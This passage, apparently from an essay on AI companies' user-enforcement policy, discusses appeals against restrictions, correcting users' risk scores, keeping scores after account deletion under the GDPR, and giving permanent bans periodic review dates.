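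Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that people behave better when they think the system is fair. Moderators may also have been able to tell who would behave well anyway. The researchers found similar results when they compared editors who were similarly active and had been on the site for a similar time, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because moderators can learn much more from reading an appeal. Both explanations support a similar conclusion for an AI company, that a person who reads appeals can shorten some restrictions without an obvious rise in repeat offences. The conclusion is weaker for attackers, who have a strong motive to write a convincing apology.

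When an appeal succeeds, the company has to correct the user's score and elevated state, as it would after repairing a faulty classifier, and lift any bans on the user's other accounts. If 30 successful appeals in a week concern the same rule, that rule has probably falsely flagged many other users, and the company can correct their records without waiting for them to appeal.

### Deletion, and a permanent ban with a review date

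Deleting an account shouldn't clear its risk score immediately, because an attacker could then delete the account after each flag and sign up again with a score of zero. The company can keep the score and a way to recognise the user until the last flag would have expired. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, but a company may be able to refuse while it still needs the data for a legitimate purpose. A short, published TTL would make a refusal easier to defend.

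The company can delete expired records and still estimate how quickly the risk of another violation falls, if it keeps anonymous counts of how many users reoffended after a week, a month or a year. It should add each case to these counts before deleting the record, because it can't reconstruct the counts later.

A company may be tempted to keep more data than it needs to enforce a permanent ban. To recognise a returning user, it can store a scrambled version of their phone number or email address and check new accounts against it. But phone companies reassign old numbers, so a ban tied to a number can eventually exclude a stranger. The company should therefore set a date to check that even a permanent ban still applies to the right person.

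In that review, the company could also check whether the ban is still justified. For example, a ban might end after three years unless a reviewer renews it and records a reason. The company would then have to justify keeping the ban, instead of the user having to justify removing it, as with a permanent label. At the rate Anthropic reported, nearly three million bans a year, reviewers couldn't read every case. Most bans would have to end automatically, and the company would individually review only people whose confirmed violations involved grave harm.
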